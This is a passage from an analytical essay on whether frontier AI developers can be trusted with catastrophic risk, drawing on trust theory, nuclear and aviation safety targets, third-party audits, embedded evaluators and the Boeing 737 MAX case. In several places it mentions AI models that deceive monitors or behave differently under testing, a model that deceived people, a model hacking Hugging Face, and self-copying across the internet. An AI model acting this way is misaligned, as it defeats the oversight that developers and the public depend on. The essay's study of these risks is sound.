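The two sides also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Some critics think a company giving up a business worth billions for fear of causing extinction would alarm the public and the staff of every other developer. Karnofsky expects the competitors to celebrate and hire the best researchers. No leading developer has done this, so there isn't much evidence for either prediction.

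### Careful by comparison, reckless by other standards

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they answer the claim that some developers are careful by writing that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless." They think Anthropic benefits from observers who judge it relative to its rivals, and that in a normal industry nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive admitted that it was endangering billions of lives.

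They cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe for civilisation, and complain that he compared AI to cars and aeroplanes when he testified to Congress. They say that if Anthropic believes its rivals have forced it to race, it should be "begging world leaders" to end the race. Amodei's essays in the autumn of 2026 came closer to doing so than his earlier statements, although Anthropic's draft bill that October asked for much less.

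Soares and Yudkowsky also believe that any team that built superintelligence with anything like today's methods would cause a catastrophe. If they are right, it hardly matters which company leads. Many researchers are less pessimistic, and Karnofsky gives humanity about an even chance of things going well even if it remains reckless. But the complaint about grading companies on a curve doesn't depend on Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism, because even Amodei's lowest estimate of the risk is 10%.

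Cutting corners can be good for business. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after the company had played down flaws in a flight control system. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries. A careful AI developer therefore can't assume that carelessness will make its rivals fall behind.

### What a comparison leaves out

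Comparing companies shows how they differ but not which mistakes they share. The leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and several hope that AI systems will help work out how to control their successors. If that hope is wrong, the most careful company could fail for the same reason as the least careful. In the example above, suppose the careful company's system would cause a catastrophe only in circumstances where the rival's would too. Building both would then leave the risk at 20%. The careful company's system would add no danger, but it would not protect anyone from the rival's system either.

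The companies also share incentives, since they all need large sums for computing and lose customers and researchers if they fall behind. Carlsmith says that Anthropic is not "at all immune" from the pressures that could lead a developer into catastrophe. Comparing it only with companies under the same pressure will not show how much that pressure has changed its behaviour.

The choice of comparison matters too. Anthropic looks careful beside xAI, but it would look less careful beside a nuclear power station or a researcher who refused to work on powerful AI. *Asks for Anthropic* calls it the best frontier developer on safety and still lists things it should fix. According to the post, a list for any other developer would contain most of the same requests "plus lots more". That supports the ranking, but it also shows that frontier developers fall short in many of the same ways.

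A company can keep its safety ranking while its standards fall, as long as its rivals' standards fall too. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026 and still came first in the Future of Life Institute's index that July. A person who had decided to support whichever company was safest would have had no reason to change her mind. If she had instead decided in advance to require a commitment to stop when safeguards are inadequate, she would have seen that Anthropic no longer met her standard.

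The careful company may also lose its lead, or stop being careful. If a less careful rival overtakes it, its supporters will have helped speed up a race that someone else wins. OpenAI's early employees had reason to think they were joining the responsible alternative to Google. Some of them left within six years to found a more careful company, but OpenAI kept its models, money and most of its staff.

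## How strong must the grounds for trust be when everyone is at risk?

A person who sets a fixed standard for AI developers, instead of comparing them with each other, has to decide how high to set it. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated the decision to trust as a bet. Let p be the chance that the other party honours the trust, G what the person gains if they do, and L what she loses if they don't. Coleman's rule is that she should trust them when

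p / (1 − p) > L / G

The odds that the trusted party proves trustworthy must be greater than the loss divided by the gain. The truster's expected gain, pG, then exceeds her expected loss, (1 − p)L.

An earlier paper, Coleman's *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, describes a banker at Hambros who took such a bet one Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner phoned to say he needed £200,000 within half an hour, or an Amsterdam shipyard would keep his ship for the weekend. The banker arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. If he expected the shipowner's future business to be worth £2,000 (an invented figure), he stood to lose 100 times what he might gain, so he needed to be more than 99% sure of getting the money back.

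The table shows how p rises with the stakes. The last column gives the number of similar decisions that would all have to be honoured for the record to be convincing. A party that was only just trustworthy enough would have a 5% chance of reaching that number without a failure.

| Loss compared with gain | p must exceed | Unbroken record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 decisions |
| 10 times | 91% | 32 |
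| 100 times | 99% | About 300 |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.9999% | About 3 million |

A bank can learn from thousands of loans, but no AI developer has made even 300 comparable decisions about catastrophic risk. Karnofsky's list of Anthropic's responsible acts had about 20 items. Even if each were an independent test of the company, 20 would be too few to justify trust when the loss is ten times the gain. The calculation also assumes that the next decision will be like the earlier ones, but the most important decision probably won't be.

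At these levels of confidence, the observer's own mistakes matter too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has completely misread a company, and a 50% chance that it would fail her if she has. Then her p can't be higher than 99.5%, even if the company's record is perfect.

*On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) criticises Coleman's model for not explaining where p comes from and for leaving out alternatives to trust, such as insurance and monitoring. For example, a banker who doubts a shipowner can ask for security instead of refusing the loan. Insurance is no use against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation, but monitoring might still help someone who will never be 99.99% sure that a company can be trusted.

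### What counts as the loss

Hambros could have lost £200,000 and carried on business as usual. Someone who bets repeatedly with sums she can afford to lose will do well on average by following Coleman's rule, but after extinction no one could bet again.

L is also hard to estimate. Suppose a woman of 40 expects to live another 40 years and thinks that advanced AI, if it goes well, will give her ten more. Considering only herself, she would lose four times what she might gain, so she should accept the bet if p is above 80%. A man with one year to live who hopes that AI will give him another 20 should accept if p is above 5%. Both have applied the rule correctly, but they would want very different things from an AI developer.

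Counting everyone else alive doesn't necessarily change the ratio, because the gain grows along with the loss. Counting future generations could change it enormously, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a cure delayed by ten years would still reach nearly all of them. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from existing is a loss of this kind. If the loss is infinite, no p below 100% is enough, and the rule would forbid any act with any chance of causing extinction. The figure of 10,000 in the table is therefore only an illustration.

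The people asking for trust can also influence how others judge the bet. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, a study of network marketing, describes recruiters who use stories to make the drawback of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit. Their listeners may then apply the rule correctly and still choose badly. An AI executive who describes the diseases his product will cure may be right, but he is supplying the listener's estimate of G, and he profits if that estimate is high.

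### Targets for reactors and airliners

Other dangerous industries have had to put a number on acceptable risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the regulator reached its figures. In 1986 it decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile. That limit is an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. It also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than once in 10,000 years for severe core damage.

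Aviation sets targets for individual failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the general aim is less than one accident caused by an aircraft's systems in 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each may happen at most once in a billion hours. European standards for large aeroplanes use that figure to define "extremely improbable", according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

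The leaders of some AI companies have stated much higher probabilities of disaster. Amodei's estimates of a catastrophe for civilisation have ranged from 10 to 25%. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20%. Demis Hassabis has declined to give a figure but called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible. Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", without saying how likely he thinks it is. The leaders of Mistral and the Chinese developers have said little comparable on record.

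These estimates are not directly comparable with the targets, because Amodei and Musk were talking about the whole industry over an indefinite period, while the nuclear target covers one reactor for one year. If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years and just met the target, the chance of at least one large release would be about 0.4%. Even a 10% risk is 25 times as high, and no reactor accident could kill everyone.

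The difference for one person is larger. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is only 1%, a tenth of Musk's lower figure, and that this risk is spread over ten years. Each person would then face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying each year, which is 2,000 times what the US regulator considers acceptable for someone living beside a reactor.

### Why the numbers are not alike

The AI leaders' figures are personal guesses, whereas engineers can calculate theirs from evidence about the parts. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, but a manufacturer can easily test each of its systems for long enough to find out how often it fails. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

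Regulators don't rely on calculated probabilities alone. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the aircraft can still land safely. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could make the flight control system push the nose down. The industry's excellent numerical target did not protect passengers when Boeing underestimated this failure.

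The nuclear regulator, the NRC, decided in 1990 that calculations of reactor risk were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Its advisers had warned about gaps in the data, imperfect understanding of the physics, and accidents that analysts might have left out. The NRC therefore uses its safety goals to judge its rules, and requires several layers of protection.

Until 1975, no method existed for calculating the overall risk of an ordinary US nuclear reactor, and by then many were already running. An AI developer could cite this as a precedent for proceeding without good numbers. But regulators in that period made pessimistic assumptions about the worst accident, required barriers to contain it, and preferred sites away from large populations. A comparable approach to AI would need a credible upper limit on the damage, and distance would not protect people from a system that might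 copy itself across the internet.

Engineers' methods also work less well for AI because safeguards may not fail independently. A model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive three. A pump behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, but when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it could not be sure that the model did. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new model may have abilities that nobody could test in the last one.

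This lack of data is a reason to distrust any precise estimate, including Amodei's, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. If a reactor's designers guessed that it had a 10% chance of destroying the country, a regulator would not treat the roughness of the guess as a reason to approve it.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

Some philosophers think a person can have grounds to object even if a company meets the standard for trustworthiness, because she never agreed to take the risk. Coleman's banker chose to let the shipowner use his bank's money, but the teacher who has never used an AI company's products has made no such choice, and most of the profit would go to other people.

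Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. That right may be overridden only if the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), explains how a risk can wrong someone even if the harm never happens. Suppose somebody hides traps along a path, and a walker happens to miss them all. She is unhurt, but on Oberdiek's account the trapper has taken a safe option from her and so reduced her freedom to shape her own life. A danger to the whole world leaves people no safe alternative.

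Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when they live under a power they can't control, even if its holder never uses it against them. His example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. He has to keep the master in a good mood, and he has no protection if the master changes his mind.

Raising p does not answer Pettit's objection, because a developer that was 99.99% certain to act well would still be deciding on its own whether to risk everyone's lives. Kretschmer (1998), in *Trust and Corruption*, makes a related criticism of theories that treat trust as a calculation. If predictability is what makes trust rational, he writes, a slave should trust his master more than a husband and wife should trust each other.

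Pettit's argument fits a developer's decision to train or release a model, because the public is subject to the developer's will when that decision is made. A law allowing the public's representatives to block the decision would reduce the developer's power over the public even if the model turned out to be no safer. The argument is harder to apply to a later loss of control, since a master chooses whether to interfere with a slave, while a developer that lost control of a model would not be choosing to harm anyone.

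Carlsmith applied a principle of this kind to Anthropic, his new employer, when he wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" and that he supported efforts to ensure none ever is. This objection goes beyond his complaint that Anthropic lacks an adequate plan, because a better plan would not change who had the power to decide. But he was writing about a risk to which he gives a double-digit probability, so his statement leaves open whether a company may impose a very small one.

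### Cars, cures and governments

A common objection is that nobody could do anything if every person at risk had to consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians who have not agreed, and aircraft fly over the houses of people who never travel. Requiring unanimous consent would give each of about eight billion people a veto over AI, and somebody would certainly use it.

This is a good objection to requiring everyone's consent, but Hansson's principle doesn't require that. Most people who face danger from traffic also benefit from roads, and laws limit how dangerously anyone may drive. Training a frontier model is much less reciprocal. The teacher does not expose Anthropic's shareholders to any similar risk, and it is unclear whether the arrangement works to her advantage. A company could improve its case by sharing the benefits more widely and giving the public a say, but it couldn't compensate her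 for a catastrophe. The rules for reactors also suggest that people will tolerate a risk they never individually accepted if it is tiny and a public body has set the limit. The risks that AI leaders describe meet neither condition.

Another reply is that delay would also lead to deaths, since advanced AI might eventually save many of the roughly 60 million people who die each year. Even if it could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, or about three-quarters of 1% of the people alive. A year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save more lives on average, even without counting future generations.

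The calculation is a real objection to delays that don't make anyone safer. Someone who asks for a year's pause should be able to say what researchers would do with it. But if a year's work could reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, the calculation supports waiting. The dying man can accept the risk for himself but not for the woman of 40, so his willingness to gamble doesn't settle the question.

Defenders of the companies also doubt that governments would be better guardians. Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, an opinion column, discusses an interview in which Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned against government use of AI for surveillance. In the columnist's summary, Ball holds that private companies lack a state's means of oppression and that their differing values will tend to balance each other. The columnist, whose work Anthropic used without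 permission to train Claude, asks why that should make the companies trustworthy, and cites the industry's surveillance of users for advertising and the $1.5 billion Anthropic is paying in a copyright settlement.

Ball's fear is reasonable. The US defence department punished Anthropic for refusing its terms on surveillance, and a state can use force, which a company cannot. But competition between companies protects poorly against extinction, since one careless company is enough to cause it. Pettit's argument applies to governments as well, and giving an official the unchecked discretion a chief executive has now would be no improvement. Voters and courts can at least restrain a democratic government. But people in other countries could neither vote nor sue, so an American law would leave most of those at risk under a power they don't control.

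### Saunders's principles for the people who decide

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2024, after resigning, he wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*, which sets out eight principles for anyone who might have to make such a decision. It begins with the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists had worried that the first test, Trinity, might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Saunders could accept the test because calculations had apparently ruled this out, but he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. A commenter on the essay replied that the calculations were good but not conclusive, and that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking them until the day of the test.

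Saunders's first principle is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. Officials kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress. When the physicist Leo Szilard and others petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms before using the bomb, the petition never reached him. Saunders thinks that, at the very least, people without money or power at stake should take part in the decision. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically enough about how it might fail.

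Saunders's second principle is not to impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be if the decision-makers were confident that their estimates weren't wrong by a factor of ten. With this tenfold margin, Coleman's rule would require p to be above 99.9% instead of 99% when the loss is 100 times the gain. Saunders also wants decision-makers to estimate costs and benefits with equal rigour, and independent reviewers to check for bias.

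He ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer. A mathematical proof of safety would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A theory good enough to calculate the risk, as in nuclear physics, comes next, followed by a detailed argument for safety that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests. Extensive tests that fail to find a danger rank below that. If tests do find a danger, the developer may understand the cause and be able to prevent all similar problems, or may have stopped only the particular behaviour, which he considers unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible. Arguments with serious flaws, or that no outsider has examined, rank lower still, and a general impression that the model is fine comes last.

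To apply this ranking to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra so soon after shelving GPT-6.1, outsiders would need to know whether the company found out why the earlier model deceived people or only trained its successor not to do so in the same tests.

Four more principles apply to companies that say they must race because it would be worse if somebody else won. They should write down in advance when they would stop, find out how close their rivals are, weigh the harm of losing against the danger of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. Saunders suggests that a developer that stops could keep its staff and have them work on making its models more reliable instead of more capable. He offers the physicist Joseph Rotblat as an example to follow. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

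The seventh principle is not to give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold accountable, and the eighth is to notice when you can no longer uphold the others. Saunders began thinking about this when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical", the most dangerous level. A senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others argued for a commitment not to, and he credits OpenAI with adding it, though he disliked leaving the chief executive as the main decision-maker.

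Saunders also applied the principles to Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047. Anthropic had suggested that a law based on liability would appeal to sceptics, who "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", though at their own peril. Saunders objected that others would share the peril, and said he expects the first AI catastrophe to come from somebody who miscalculated a risk or didn't believe in it. He gave Anthropic some credit for later softening its position.

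Saunders's principles are more demanding than the companies' own frameworks, but they leave room for judgement where a company would most want it. "As broad as possible under the circumstances" could mean a vote in Congress or a conversation between two directors, and a company can make benefits look ten times as large as downsides by being optimistic about medical advances. He admits that people may reasonably disagree with his principles, and asks them to work out their own before they face the decision. If employees see bad decisions going uncorrected and can't find anyone to hold the leaders accountable, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

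## Can outside checks take the place of trust?

Outside checks are supposed to replace a developer's assurances with claims that others can test. Before July 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored its AI agents, although its monitors mainly watched its staff's coding tools and covered research much less. To make that claim testable, OpenAI would have had to state what share of all its agents the monitors covered. An outsider could then have taken a sample of agents' records, planted some misbehaviour among them and checked whether the monitors raised an alert. Anyone who had done this in June would probably have found the gap in research coverage without having to judge OpenAI's character.

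### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for third-party audits, in which outsiders with access to non-public information examine a company's systems and claims. The auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The comparison matters because a company that claimed very little could be truthful and still dangerous.

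The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems (including loss of control), theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. An auditor might confirm that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's researchers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool the day after the test, or store the model weights insecurely.

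Auditors would therefore need access to the company's models and to records of its computing use and decision-making. Computing records can expose an undisclosed training run, and interviews can reveal whether staff follow the written rules. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much she must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | Feasible? |
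|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months; several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | The system probably matches its description, if the company has been honest | Yes, and auditors have run early pilots |
| AAL-2 | Months at least; some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, computing and incident records, and staff interviews | Significant mistakes across the company would probably have come to light, but deliberate deception might not | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
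| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Even subtle errors, and probably deception, would have come to light | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | The company is not hiding anything that would change the verdict | Not yet |

The authors think that every frontier developer should start with AAL-1, and that the companies with the most capable models should soon move up to AAL-2. At both levels, outsiders still have to trust that the company is not lying to its auditor. The audits that are feasible now could therefore replace much of the trust people place in a developer's competence, but not all the trust they place in its honesty.

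A December 2025 survey of current practice concluded that auditing, as the survey defined it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, tested models once instead of continuously, worked under confidential contracts, and rarely looked at how companies made decisions. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models was among the first to reach AAL-1.

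Some of the authors work at organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. Much of the plan would not apply to models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, because it deals mainly with developers that keep their model weights private.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Some AI developers had already shown outsiders a good deal by the spring of 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. But METR could disclose a developer's non-public information only with that developer's approval.

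In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. The terms then became the main dispute. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

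On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

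Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But Anthropic chose METR, and only Anthropic's own promise obliges it to keep METR in that role.

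By the end of November, METR had published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The estimate was not obviously convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders could not have worked it out from system cards.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

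Bank supervision also shows that outside examiners can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve examiners, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve at least had legal powers over the bank, but used them too slowly. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic but can't make the company act on it.

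### The assessors inside OpenAI

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for the first phase. The details below come from the companies' announcements, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The publisher of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI.

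| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and how well monitors catch it | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
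| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team that managers ignored a warning. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also give it some control over the kind of evidence that would be most damaging.

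Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff's messaging service (NPR, reposted in HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about retaliation would probably say nothing.

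OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The current arrangements are reasonable for a pilot, but they are not the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work.

METR's access to Anthropic has much in common with AAL-2, although six people may not be able to cover the whole company. OpenAI's assessors will have unusually deep access to some models and records, but each has a narrow task, and nobody has the job of combining their findings into a judgement about OpenAI as a whole.

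### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed it.

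The promises had no deadlines for two months, until the White House met the companies on 3 December and announced some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

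Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, because each company hires its own and the announced milestones don't include publishing the auditor's findings. The accord does bring in Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose outside evaluators are much less well documented.

### What the law requires

Laws can make a developer submit to checks it would rather avoid. The main binding rules differ in how much they let outsiders see.

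| Law | What the developer must show, and to whom | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments, model tests and serious incidents for the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; powers to enforce them since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, to the public; critical incidents and summaries of the risks of internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
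| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, to the public; safety incidents, to a state office within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU has the strongest powers to investigate. The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to a model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the law, but it must show that it does so in another way.

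SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information and to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer must say how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could plausibly argue that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

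Two state measures deal with outside checkers more directly. Illinois's SB 315 calls for outside audits every year. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify developers. Certification was to be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. A developer seeking that defence would have had an obvious reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

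The size of penalties matters too. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue can treat a $1 million fine as a cost of doing business, because the fine is a 50,000th of that revenue. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion.

Courts can also act under older laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If the court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. But Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits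 from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. In a lawsuit, a court can compel a company to hand over internal messages that no evaluator could see. But a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

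### How Boeing came to check itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its checking because it doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part itself. Under older arrangements, the FAA appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected its own, and they reported to Boeing's managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

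Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, a new version of the 737 with larger engines. It added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in some conditions. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds and needed agreement from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let a reading from a single sensor trigger it, and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. That March, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training, who still thought it worked only at high speeds, agreed. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about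 MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

Some of the people checking the aircraft asked the right questions. In 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor, and congressional investigators later found that the engineer's concern had not reached the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

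In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA then calculated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

Boeing chose the checkers, paid them and controlled most of what the FAA heard. Any one of these alone might have been tolerable. An engineer paid by Boeing could still have raised the alarm if she had reported directly to the FAA, and an FAA office that relied on Boeing's engineers might have noticed the change to MCAS if it had had a full description of the new version. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in choosing the people who act on its behalf and banned manufacturers from interfering with those people's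 work.

METR is more independent of Anthropic than Boeing's engineers were of Boeing, because it does not depend on Anthropic for its salaries and can publish over Anthropic's objections. But Anthropic chose METR, and both METR and OpenAI's assessors depend on the companies for most of their information. Apollo must involve OpenAI if an unapproved employee contacts it, which resembles the route by which warnings at Boeing failed to reach the FAA. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord could be even closer to Boeing's arrangement if the company both chooses and pays them.

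Payment is a particular problem when auditors have few potential clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, a year before the energy company's accounting fraud came to light. If three auditing firms shared the accord's six signatories equally and did no other work, losing one client would cost a firm half its income. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Under a stronger remedy, developers would pay into a common fund and a regulator would assign the auditors.

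### When audits weaken honest conduct

Onora O'Neill's objection to audit would apply even if every auditor were independent. In her Reith Lectures she argued that Britain's growing systems of targets and inspections had distorted the work they were meant to improve. Officials choose indicators because they are easy to measure, and even the people who design them know they are at best substitutes for the real aims. Professionals then have to spend their time on the indicators. A hospital can meet a waiting-time target by treating the quickest cases first, though the sickest patients do worse.

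An AI developer could respond in the same way. If an auditor counted how many dangerous-capability tests a company ran before each release, the company could run many easy ones. If staff had to answer every serious alert within 30 minutes, they would learn to write a plausible explanation by the deadline. They would begin to focus on completing the form instead of asking whether the model was safe. Some might stop reporting doubts that the form didn't cover, and a company could have a perfect audit while its safety culture (the shared habits that decide how it treats warnings, errors and pressure to hurry) got worse.

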